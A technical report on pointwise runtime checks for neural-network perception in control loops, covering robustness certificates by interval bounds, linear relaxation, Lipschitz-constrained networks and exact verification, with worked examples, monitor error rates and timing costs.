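# Pointwise Runtime Checks for Neural Networks: Local Robustness, Calibrated Confidence and Their Cost in Time

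## What a pointwise check is and where it sits in a control loop

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, for instance the pixels of a camera image into the position of a vehicle. A training procedure fits the function to examples. Engineers use such networks in cars, aircraft and robots for perception tasks that they do not know how to program directly, but the networks are sometimes wrong. A pointwise check runs during operation and passes or fails the network's output for a single input. If the output passes, the rest of the system may act on it; otherwise the system has to do something else, such as take another picture, brake or call a human operator.

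This report takes the word "pointwise" from *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), which applies it to tests of local robustness (whether the prediction stays the same for every slightly altered version of the input) and to thresholds on calibrated confidence (confidence that agrees, on average, with observed accuracy). Most of the literature uses the broader terms "runtime monitor" and "safety monitor". A monitor may compare successive video frames or read extra sensors, whereas a pointwise check uses only the current input and the network.

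### One cycle of the loop

A computer steers a physical process in repeated cycles. A sensor takes a measurement, a program computes a command from it, and an actuator applies the command until the next one arrives. Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, in *Computer Control*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the time between measurements, called the control period, is constant and all computation has to finish within a given time. Lengthening the period can make the system unstable. In their simulation of a disk-drive arm, a controller converted from an analogue design performed almost as well as the original with a period of 0.3 time units but became unstable at 1.4, while a controller designed for the longer period worked. An engineer who lengthens the period to fit in a slow check may therefore have to redesign the controller as well.

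When the sensor is a camera, a network sits between the measurement and the controller. In an experimental Boeing system for taxiing aircraft, for example, a network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle from each image, and the controller steers using those estimates. A wrong estimate moves the plane to the wrong place, and the next image is taken from there, so the error affects later commands too.

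The check goes between the network and the controller. Păsăreanu and colleagues write it as a function of two arguments, which in slightly simplified notation is

check(f, x) = pass or fail,

where f is the network and x the input. Both arguments matter. The same image can pass with one network and fail with another, because the check may use anything the network computes on the way to its output. The right answer is not among the arguments, since a system that had it would not need the network. A check can only test for some property that right outputs tend to have and wrong ones tend to lack, and the kinds of check differ mainly in which property they use. Some tools return more than two values: *Prophecy* (2025), which extracts rules about a network's internal values, labels each output correct, incorrect or uncertain, and a designer who uses it in a loop still has to decide whether "uncertain"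 counts as a pass.

Safety engineers have long placed guards further downstream, where they check the controller's command instead of the perception. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) survey such guards in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. The guards either overwrite an unsafe action after a learned controller has chosen it or remove unsafe actions from its options beforehand. But such a guard needs to know where the vehicle is. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional safety monitors often assume the position estimate is correct. That assumption is doubtful when a neural network does the perception. Both kinds of guard must compute while the world keeps changing, as Könighofer and colleagues note.

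### Why testing before deployment does not replace it

Developers can't prove beforehand that a perception system does its job, as they might hope to with ordinary software, because the job has no mathematical definition. Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that no one can write down exactly what it means to recognise a cat in an image, which is the reason for using a trained network. Developers can prove narrower properties and measure accuracy on a test set, but the space of possible images is far too large for any test set to cover.

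It is also impossible to know in advance which images a network will receive. Ferreira and colleagues group unexpected images by the cause of the problem. An image may show something from a category missing from the training data, such as a dog crossing the road. Familiar objects may look different than they did in training, such as a truck lying on its side or pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images came from summer. Fog, dusk or a faulty sensor can degrade the image, and someone may paint lines on the road to cause a mistake. Even the best networks also get some ordinary images wrong.

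The size of the effect is hard to guess beforehand. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small object detector to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The detector made an error on 20.2 percent of 2,212 synthetic test images of runways absent from the training data. When they artificially degraded the same images, the heaviest fog raised the share to 29.3 percent and the strongest random pixel noise raised it to 81.6 percent. Accuracy measured on the clean images would have been a fair guide to performance in the fog but useless for predicting performance under the noise.

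The earlier work is still necessary when a system has a runtime check, since developers have to build and test the check itself before deployment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also notes that some properties verified at the design stage cannot be monitored in a running system.

### Scores, probabilities and distances

A forward pass is one evaluation of the network on one input. It is the natural unit for measuring how long a check takes, because the system has to run one forward pass anyway.

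In classification the network chooses one of a fixed set of classes. The forward pass produces one number per class, the class scores or logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, zₘ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)).

Suppose the scores for "runway", "road" and "field" are 4, 2 and 1. Softmax takes their exponentials, about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each by their sum to give 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. This preserves the order of the scores, so the prediction stays the same. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes, here 4 − 2 = 2. These quantities take almost no computation once the scores exist. *TERMon* (2026), a hardware monitor for small embedded devices, computes the top softmax probability, a top-two margin and the entropy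 (how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes) directly from the scores (logits), without running the network again. However, a softmax value of 0.84 does not necessarily mean an 84 percent chance of being right. Softmax gives any set of scores the form of probabilities, and Ferreira and colleagues list high confidence in wrong outputs among the standing problems of neural networks.

A regression network returns a quantity, such as metres from the centre line. It has no competing classes, so there is no margin, and an output counts as correct if it is within some tolerance. Many ready-made checks assume a classifier. Păsăreanu and colleagues give this as one reason they could not use such checks on TaxiNet. For their safety analysis, they divided its outputs into bands and treated each band as a class.

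Some checks also need a measure of the distance between two inputs. Two common measures are the maximum norm (L∞), which takes the largest change in any single number of the input, and the Euclidean norm (L2), which takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order, so the phrase "all inputs within distance ε" is incomplete unless the norm is named. For example, a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice, gives a distance of 0.01 in the maximum norm and about 4.6 in the Euclidean norm. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 in both.

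### Four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the check passes or fails it, which makes four cases. Dario and colleagues report enough to fill in all four for one of their monitors on the clean runway images. During training it stores the ranges that the values in the network's logits layer take when a detection is correct, and in operation it fails an output whose values fall outside them. An image counts as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported one where there was none. Per 1,000 images:

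| | Check passes | Check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 732 | 66 | 798 |
| Output wrong | 162 | 40 | 202 |
| Total | 894 | 106 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is the share of all inputs that pass the check, here (732 + 162) / 1,000, or 89.4 percent. A false alarm is a correct output that the check rejects, and there are 66. A missed error is a wrong output that the check accepts, and there are 162.

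Papers report these counts over different denominators, which makes the figures easy to misread. The 66 false alarms are 6.6 percent of all images but 8.3 percent of the right outputs. The 162 missed errors are 16.2 percent of all images but 80 percent of the wrong outputs, so the check caught one error in five. Among the outputs the controller receives, the share of errors is 162 / 894, or 18.1 percent, compared with 20.2 percent without the check.

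A count of caught errors means little without the number of rejections it took to catch them, so it helps to compare a monitor with one that rejects images at random. Rejecting 106 images in 1,000 at random would catch about 21 wrong outputs, so this monitor, which caught 40, does roughly twice as well as chance. In the same experiment, a simpler monitor that tests only properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, rejected 191 clean images in 1,000 and caught 41 errors, where the same number of random rejections would have caught about 39. It did far better on heavily degraded images, which it was designed for. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also found that two of the monitors it compared were no better than a random one at reducing hazard.

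A monitor that does well frame by frame may still do poorly in a vehicle. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, simulated a car whose pedestrian detector triggered an emergency brake, and added a monitor that could also trigger the brake. (Part of the monitor compared successive frames, so it was more than a pointwise check.) Measured frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors, with false alarms on 6.5 percent of frames. It prevented half of the accidents, but it cut the car's driving time by 80 percent. Much of the gap between the per-frame and driving results probably arose because the car, once stopped, stayed stopped for the rest of the run. Each run had 220 frames, so even a low rate of false alarms per frame made at least one very likely.

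### What to ask of a check

For every check, we need to know what passing it guarantees, which errors it catches, and how long it takes. The table shows the errors caught for one network and one set of images. The time depends partly on the number of forward passes, but a controller with a fixed period also needs to know the worst-case time, which can't be inferred from a good average.

A pass can support two different kinds of guarantee. One kind concerns the input at hand. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the standard form, which is that the network assigns the same class to an input x* and to every input within distance ε of it in a chosen norm. A valid proof establishes this for x*, whatever other inputs the system has met or will meet.

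The other kind of statement concerns an average. Examples are "Of the outputs that pass, 18 percent are wrong" and any claim about calibration. Even robustness has an averaged version. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) requires only that pairs of nearby inputs drawn from the real world give nearby outputs with high probability. An average does not show whether the output for the controller's current image is right. It also applies only to the population of inputs it came from. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume in their analysis that the distribution of inputs stays fixed over time.

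The runway figures illustrate what happens when that assumption fails. Under the strongest pixel noise, the monitor from the table still passed 86.8 percent of the images, barely fewer than before, but 89 percent of the outputs it passed were wrong. An operator watching only the pass rate would have seen almost no sign of these errors.

A proof about a single input does not weaken in this way, because it is not about a population. But it shows only that the prediction stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of the input, and a network can give the same wrong answer everywhere in that neighbourhood.

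## Proving local robustness with fast bounds

A proof of local robustness computes a lower bound on the margin that holds for every input in a neighbourhood, since even a tiny neighbourhood of an image contains too many images to test one by one. If the bound is positive, no input in the neighbourhood gets a different label. At least three methods of computing this bound are fast enough to consider using at runtime: intervals, linear relaxation and Lipschitz constants.

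### What a certificate implies

Write F(x) for the class that the network predicts at input x. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, write local robustness at x as the condition that for every input x′

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

The inputs x′ within distance ε of x form the ball around x. In the maximum norm this ball is a box, since each number in the input can vary independently by up to ε. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2026) states the definition more generally, with any set of allowed changes in place of the ball.

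In operation, x is the image from the camera. Suppose it is a noisy copy of some clean image x₀, at most ε away. The system does not have x₀, but because distance is symmetric, x₀ lies in the ε-ball around x. A certificate for that ball therefore proves that F(x₀) = F(x), so the noise did not change the label.

This conclusion depends on the noise being smaller than ε, which is a property of the camera that the check cannot test. Even then, the label may be wrong, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, because a pass rules out errors caused by the noise but not those the network makes on clean images. Whether robust predictions are also correct more often is a separate, empirical question.

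A sound check cannot certify every input unless the network gives them all the same label. For example, any input closer than ε to the boundary between "runway" and "road" has a neighbour with the other label, so the check must fail it. As ε grows, more inputs fail for this reason.

A sound check never passes an input at which the network is not robust. Every check that relies on a valid lower bound is sound, but the bound may be too low. If the true minimum of the margin over the ball is 0.4 but the computed bound is −0.2, the check rejects an input at which the network is robust. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call this incompleteness error a false negative. Exact solvers avoid such errors, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

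### A small example

A network with two inputs and two classes is enough to compare the methods. ReLU(z) means max(0, z), which is the most common nonlinear step in neural networks. Let the scores be

score A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and score B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the input (1, 0.5) the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the network predicts A with a margin of 1. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.3, the input stays within a ball of radius 0.3 in the maximum norm, with x₁ between 0.7 and 1.3 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8.

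The true minimum margin is easy to find by hand here. Where x₁ is at least x₂, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which has its minimum of 0.4 at x₂ = 0.2. In the rest of the box, x₂ exceeds x₁ and the margin is larger. The minimum is positive, so the network is robust at this input for ε = 0.3. It stays robust for every ε below 0.5. At ε = 0.5, x₂ can reach 0, where the two scores tie.

### Intervals

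Interval bound propagation computes a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer Wx + b have ranges with midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs have ranges with midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. A ReLU then raises any negative end of a range to 0. After the last layer, the check passes if the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score.

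In the example, x₁ + x₂ has midpoint 1.5 and half-width 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so it lies in [0.9, 2.1]. The second sum, x₁ − x₂, has midpoint 0.5 and the same half-width, so it lies in [−0.1, 1.1], and the ReLU turns this into [0, 1.1]. The lower bound on the margin is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the check fails, which is an incompleteness error.

The error comes from treating the two scores as if they varied independently. Score A reaches 0.9 only when x₁ is 0.7, and score B reaches 1.1 only when x₁ is 1.3, so no single input produces both. In deeper networks, the same error occurs at every layer, and the ranges tend to widen quickly.

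The method multiplies by W once for the midpoints and by |W| once for the half-widths, so it takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Maleki and Adibi describe it as very fast but crude, and note that it is often used in training.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation avoids much of this error by tracking how each intermediate value depends on the inputs. CROWN is the best-known such method, and the earlier Fast-Lin works in nearly the same way. The margin would be a linear function of the inputs if not for the ReLUs, so the method replaces each ReLU with straight lines that bound it.

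The first step is to find a range [l, u] for the number entering each ReLU. If the range is entirely positive, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged. If it is entirely negative, the output is 0. Neither case needs any approximation. In the remaining case, where l is negative and u positive, the ReLU bends somewhere inside the range. Its output then lies below the line that joins its values at the two ends,

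ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l),

and a second line bounds it from below. The next step substitutes these lines into the formula for the margin, working backwards from the output to the inputs. The result is a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the true margin, and minimising a linear function over a box takes one step: set each input to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller.

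In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.9, 2.1], so the first ReLU changes nothing. The second has the range [−0.1, 1.1], and its upper line is 11/12 · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Substituting gives

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 11/12 · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = x₁/12 + 23x₂/12 − 11/120.

Both coefficients are positive, so the smallest value is 0.35, at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, and the check passes. This is 0.05 below the true value of 0.4 because a line replaces one bent function.

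The amount of computation depends heavily on the network's depth. Working backwards from one number to the inputs takes about as many multiplications as a forward pass. The example needs only one such sweep, because the ranges entering the ReLUs come directly from the inputs. In a deeper network, the ranges inside the later layers need their own sweeps, roughly two for each hidden unit, one for each end of its range. For an image network with thousands of hidden units, this takes as much arithmetic as thousands of forward passes, although hardware can do many of them in parallel. A faster variant computes the inner ranges with interval arithmetic and sweeps back only for the final margins. It takes as much computation as two forward passes plus about one for each rival class, but its bounds are looser.

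### A Lipschitz constant computed in advance

Both methods so far repeat all their work for each input, whereas a Lipschitz constant lets developers do nearly all the work before deployment. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. If the margin at x is m and the margin function has constant K, then no input within ε of x can have a margin below m − Kε. The check is therefore a single comparison, which passes if m > Kε.

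Leino and colleagues build this test into the network itself and call the result a GloRo net, short for "globally robust". Let K_i be a constant for the score of class i, and let j be the predicted class. Within the ball, score j can fall by at most K_j ε and a rival score i can rise by at most K_i ε. The GloRo net adds one more output,

y⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε over all rival classes i,

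which is the highest level that any rival could reach relative to the predicted class. If y⊥ is the largest output, the network withholds its prediction, which amounts to a failed check. Otherwise the prediction comes with a certificate. The combination also has a property across the whole input space. If the check uses radius ε/2, any two inputs that pass and lie within ε of each other must have the same label, since the point halfway between them is in both balls.

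In the example, each score has constant 2 in the maximum norm, because moving both inputs by 0.1 in the right directions changes their sum or difference by 0.2. The constants add up to 4, so at ε = 0.3 the check requires a margin above 1.2. The margin is 1, so the check fails. It certifies this input only for ε below 0.25.

Adding the constants assumes that the worst change for score A and the worst change for score B happen together. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that uses the constant of the difference between two scores. For this small network that constant is 2, so the check would certify every ε below 0.5, which is the true radius. But exact constants are very hard to find for a real network. Developers usually multiply the constants of the individual layers instead, which gives 4 again in this example.

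| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 0.3 | Certifies ε up to | Cost at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.2 | 0.25 | about 2 forward passes |
| Linear relaxation | 0.35 | 0.42 | from a few forward passes to thousands |
| Lipschitz constant 4 | −0.2 | 0.25 | the forward pass that has to run anyway |
| True minimum | 0.4 | 0.5 | by hand, here |

The Lipschitz check is attractive because it is fast. Leino and colleagues certified predictions on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, in a total of 0.4 seconds. A method that computes a separate Lipschitz bound around each image took 5.8 seconds, and one based on linear programming took 42 minutes. These times are for large batches on a graphics card, so dividing them by 10,000 gives the average time per image in a batch, not the delay for one image checked on its own.

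### Why the network has to be trained for the bound

The Lipschitz check rejects nearly every input when it is applied to an ordinary network. Leino and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in the normal way and reached 85.7 percent accuracy on the test images, but the check could certify none of them at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Some of those failures were probably incompleteness errors, since a standard attack that searches the ball for an input with a different label found none for 31.9 percent of the images. The computed Lipschitz constant was above ten million, whereas the steepest slope they could find near a test image averaged about 96. Brau and colleagues add that such a network's margin may be large at an input and vanish within a very short distance, so a large margin is evidence of robustness only if the constant is known and small.

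A better estimate of the constant would help only a little, because ordinary training does not favour small slopes or decision boundaries far from the examples. Certified training puts the bound into the training objective. In a GloRo net, the extra output is treated as one more class that is never the correct label, so the usual training procedure penalises the network on every training image that it fails to classify correctly or fails to certify. With this training, the same architecture had a constant of 15.8 on CIFAR-10. It classified 77.0 percent of the images correctly, and 58.4 percent were both correct and certified.

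So certification lowers accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and lengthens training from three and a half minutes to about an hour and a half. Accuracy falls because a network with a small constant can't change its scores quickly, which it needs to do to separate images of different classes that lie close together. Leino and colleagues prove that using one constant for the whole input space is no handicap in principle. If a network can certify a finite set of points with bounds computed separately around each point, some other network gives the same predictions and certifies them all with a single constant. But the theorem only shows that such a network exists, and training may not find it.

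A network of any size has to be trained for the specific check that will be used on it, whether that check uses intervals or linear relaxation. Maleki and Adibi report that when a network is trained against interval bounds, a different method such as CROWN can certify fewer inputs than interval bounds do, even though CROWN is usually more precise. A team that wants a runtime certificate should therefore choose the check before training the network.

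### How accurate certified networks have become

Most recent Lipschitz networks are designed to have a fixed Lipschitz constant. Their weight matrices are orthogonal or nearly orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and the whole network has constant 1 in the Euclidean norm. Brau and colleagues give the resulting certificate as the margin divided by √2. The √2 appears because the two highest scores can move towards each other.

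The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest figures so far for such networks on most of the benchmarks it used. The table compares them with results for the GloRo net from 2021 and BRONet from 2025. Some of the networks were also trained on images from a generative model. ImageNet is a much harder set, with photographs in 1,000 classes.

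| Data set and Euclidean ε | Network | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet, artificial images added | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt, artificial images added | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet, artificial images added | 52.3% | 40.7% |
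| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been large. The best network in the table is more accurate than the ordinary, uncertifiable one that Leino and colleagues trained in 2021, though it is far bigger. On ImageNet, accuracy remains well below that of ordinary classifiers and is another 16 points lower at the larger radius.

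Certified accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct and pass the runtime check, which is only one of the check's four possible outcomes. For every 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the best network classifies 927 correctly. The check passes 817 of these and rejects the other 110, which are false alarms. The remaining 73 outputs are wrong, and certified accuracy doesn't measure how many of them pass. On ImageNet, the check rejects more than a quarter of the correct outputs at the smaller radius and almost half at radius 1.

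The forward pass itself may also become slower, and with it any certificate that requires one, because the network may be larger. The LipNeXt network in the ImageNet rows has about two billion parameters at either radius, compared with 86 million for BRONet. At the smaller radius, its certified accuracy is half a percentage point higher than that of the BRONet trained with artificial images.

Designers have some choice about how much accuracy to give up. For example, the two ImageNet networks in *LipNeXt* were trained for different radii. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes similar control over networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. Designers have less choice of architecture. Standard attention layers, the central component of the transformer networks now widely used in vision and language, have no finite Lipschitz constant,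 and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A certified choice of action in a controller

When a check fails on a network that chooses actions, the controller still has to act. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the bounds to choose the action rather than just to check it. In their main experiment, a simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent, whose position it measures with some error. At each step, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units estimates the future reward for each of 11 changes of heading. An ordinary controller takes the action with the highest estimate, but theirs uses Fast-Lin to compute a lower bound on each estimate over all positions within ε of the measured one, and takes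 the action with the highest lower bound.

In the collision task, computing the bounds raised the average time per step from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds on a desktop processor. In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a moving cart with a smaller network, the time rose from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds. Steps therefore took about three to six times as long, much less than the number of sweeps would suggest, partly because the program computed the bounds for all actions in parallel. The standard deviation in the collision task was 1.62 milliseconds, nearly as large as the average, so some steps took considerably longer.

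The method helped when measurements were wrong. In the pole task, where a perfect run earns a reward of 200, the ordinary controller averaged 105 when an adversary shifted every measurement by up to 0.075 to mislead the network. The certified choice with ε = 0.1 restored the average to 200. Tighter bounds would have made little difference. In the collision task, a slower method that computes them chose the same action on more than 99 percent of steps when ε was below 0.1.

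Each action comes with a certificate, an upper limit on how much estimated reward the controller might be giving up by not knowing the true position. A designer could use this limit as a pointwise check by rejecting actions for which it is too large. But the guarantee assumes that the network has learned to estimate reward correctly, and its estimates, like a classifier's labels, can be stable and still wrong.

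Brau and colleagues judge relaxation methods of this kind too slow even for soft real-time systems, which can tolerate an occasional late answer. Their assessment and that of Everett and colleagues concern networks of very different sizes. Everett and colleagues used networks with at most 128 hidden units in these two tasks. For Fast-Lin on a classifier of handwritten digits, they cite only an upper limit of 200 milliseconds per image, and a camera network in a vehicle is usually much larger than such a classifier.

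### Choosing ε

ε is easiest to choose when the input comes from a sensor with known errors. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations of the measurement error, which robot builders can often find in the sensor's data sheet, to cover the true value with 95 percent confidence. They also allow a different ε for each input, since an angle and a velocity have different units and some inputs may be known exactly. In the collision task, only the other agent's position had an ε above zero.

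An ε that is too large is also harmful. The robot in the collision task earned more reward as ε rose to about 0.1, and much less beyond about 0.2. At ε = 2 it moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. When an adversary disturbed the measurements, the best ε was close to the size of the disturbance. The best ε was smaller for random noise, because random noise seldom produces the worst case.

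The rule of two standard deviations covers one measurement with 95 percent confidence, but a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and some of their errors will almost certainly exceed two standard deviations. To cover all of them at once with the same confidence, ε in the maximum norm has to be about 4.3 standard deviations if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

Researchers working on image classifiers usually choose ε by convention. Leino and colleagues chose their radii because earlier papers had used them. Hu and colleagues tested at 36/255 because it is customary for Lipschitz methods, and at 1 because it is customary for randomized smoothing, which estimates robustness from many noisy copies of the input. These conventions make papers comparable, but they are not based on any particular camera.

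A Euclidean radius of 36/255 is also smaller than it looks. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, each number can change by only about 0.65 of a step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Changing every number by one full step would be invisible to people, but it exceeds this radius. The certificate does cover a change of 36 steps if only one number changes.

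Such a ball can be a poor model of a real disturbance such as fog. Suppose a thin haze brightens every number in the image by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hazy image is then about 5.5 from the original in Euclidean distance, almost 40 times the certified radius, though a person would recognise the scene at once. In the maximum norm, a ball of radius 0.1 would contain the hazy image, but also every other pattern of pixel noise up to 0.1, including patterns that no fog produces. A network's answer may stay the same under the haze but change under one of these patterns, in which case no certificate for the ball exists. The runway detector in the experiment by Dario and colleagues was unevenly sensitive in this way and made far more errors under strong pixel noise than in the heaviest fog.

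Glare drives a patch of pixels to full brightness and erases what was there, so those pixels may be off by almost the whole scale while the rest of the image is nearly unchanged. A single ε for all pixels would have to be close to 1 to cover this error, and the ball would then contain almost every image. A separate ε for each pixel would fit better, but the system would first have to identify which pixels the glare has hit.

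The general definition that De Palma and Urban use also allows us to replace the ball with a set of changes that the disturbance can actually cause. In the simplest model, fog of density a mixes each value z of the clear image with a fixed grey c to give x = (1 − a)z + ac, so z = c + (x − c)/(1 − a). All the clear images that could lie behind a foggy one therefore form a straight line, and 1/(1 − a) gives the position along it. Linear relaxation can compute a bound over that line just as it does over a box, with one varying number instead of thousands. Everett and colleagues did something similar for the video game Pong, where an adversary moved the ball on the screen by a few pixels. Their controller considered only images with the ball shifted by up to ε pixels, which were few enough for it to run the network on each one.

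The usefulness of such sets depends on how accurately they model real conditions. Real fog thickens with distance and scatters the light of headlamps, so the clear image may not lie on the line. The proof would then still hold for every image on the line, but it would not show that the fog left the label unchanged.

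## Exact robustness verification and cascades of checkers

An exact check is both sound and complete, so it avoids the incompleteness errors of fast bounds, but its running time varies enormously from one input to the next. Researchers have therefore proposed cascades, which run fast checks on every input and use the exact check only when the fast ones are inconclusive.

### Why exact checking is hard

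A counterexample to robustness at x is an input within ε of x that gets a different label. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one forward pass, but finding one can be very hard. Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022) note in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, citing Katz and colleagues (2017), that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

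A simplified proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle with variables that are each true or false and a list of clauses such as "p is true, or q is false, or r is true". The task is to satisfy every clause at once, which is a standard NP-complete problem. We can build a network that contains the puzzle. It has one input per variable, ranging from 0 for false to 1 for true. For the clause above it computes

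ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r),

which is 0 if a true-or-false assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. For each variable the network also computes p − ReLU(2p − 1), which is the distance from p to the nearer of 0 and 1 and acts as a penalty for values in between. Let score A be the sum of all these terms, and fix score B at 0.5.

If the puzzle has a solution, score A is 0 at that solution and the label is B. If the puzzle has no solution, score A is at least 1 everywhere, because every true-or-false assignment violates some clause, and moving away from the assignment adds at least as much in penalties as it subtracts from that clause's term. At the midpoint, where every input is 0.5, the clause terms are all 0, the penalties total at least 1.5 and the label is A. So the network is robust at the midpoint, for ε = 0.5 in the maximum norm, exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An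 exact check that was always fast would also solve all these puzzles fast.

This result concerns the worst case. Many networks and inputs are much easier, and the practical question is how many.

### Splitting unstable neurons

Exact verification is difficult because of unstable neurons, whose ReLU input is negative for some points in the ball and positive for others. If no neuron is unstable, the network is linear throughout the ball and linear relaxation gives the exact minimum margin. Branch and bound splits the problem by the sign of an unstable neuron's ReLU input and computes a new bound for each case.

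The small network with score A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and score B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows the effect. At the input (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.45 in the maximum norm, the true minimum margin is 0.1, but linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.1, so the check wrongly fails. The only unstable neuron is the one that receives x₁ − x₂, which ranges from −0.4 to 1.4. Splitting it gives two cases:

- If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the ReLU passes it through unchanged. The margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
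- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, score B is 0. The margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6.

Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust at this input. A single split has removed the incompleteness error.

With more unstable neurons, some cases need further splits. Twenty unstable neurons have about a million combinations of signs, and each additional neuron doubles that number. The search usually examines far fewer cases, because a case with a positive bound needs no more splitting. It can also stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, whereas a proof of robustness has to cover every case.

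Solvers differ largely in how they choose splits and compute bounds. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes several of them. One early branch-and-bound solver computes quick bounds for each possible split and chooses the split with the tightest bounds. αβ-CROWN adds the sign of each split neuron to the linear relaxation as a constraint, and it can process many cases in parallel on a graphics card. Marabou treats the network as a system of constraints and searches for values that satisfy all of them. It is built around the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, and delays handling the ReLUs for as long as possible.

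### Searching region by region

Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, avoid constraint solving altogether. Their algorithm relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions. Within a region each ReLU is either on everywhere or off everywhere, so the network is linear there, and the boundaries between regions and between classes are flat. The distance from x to a flat surface w·z + b = 0 has a simple formula. In the Euclidean norm it is

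|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

and the nearest point on the surface, called the projection of x, is equally easy to compute. A graphics card can do thousands of these calculations at once.

The algorithm keeps a queue of regions to examine, starting with the one that contains x. For each region it does the following:

1. It computes the distance from x to each decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class ties with another.
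2. If a decision boundary is closer than ε, it runs the network on the projection of x onto that boundary. If the label differs from that of x, or the two classes tie, the projection is a counterexample and the answer is "not robust".
3. If the projection has the same label as x, it lies outside the region, where the formula for the boundary no longer applies. The boundary may or may not pass through the part of the region inside the ball, so the answer is "unknown".
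4. If no decision boundary is closer than ε, it computes the distance to the surface where each neuron switches on or off. Whenever that distance is below ε, it adds the region on the other side to the queue, unless it has already been there.

If the queue runs out without a decision boundary closer than ε, the network is robust at x.

At the same input (1, 0.5) in the small network, both ReLUs are on, and the decision boundary is the line x₂ = 0, at a distance of 0.5. The neuron that receives x₁ − x₂ switches off at the line x₁ = x₂, at a distance of 0.35. This is within the Euclidean ε of 0.4, so the algorithm queues the region beyond that line. There the decision boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 0, at a distance of 1.06, and no new region is close enough to queue, so the algorithm has proved robustness after two regions.

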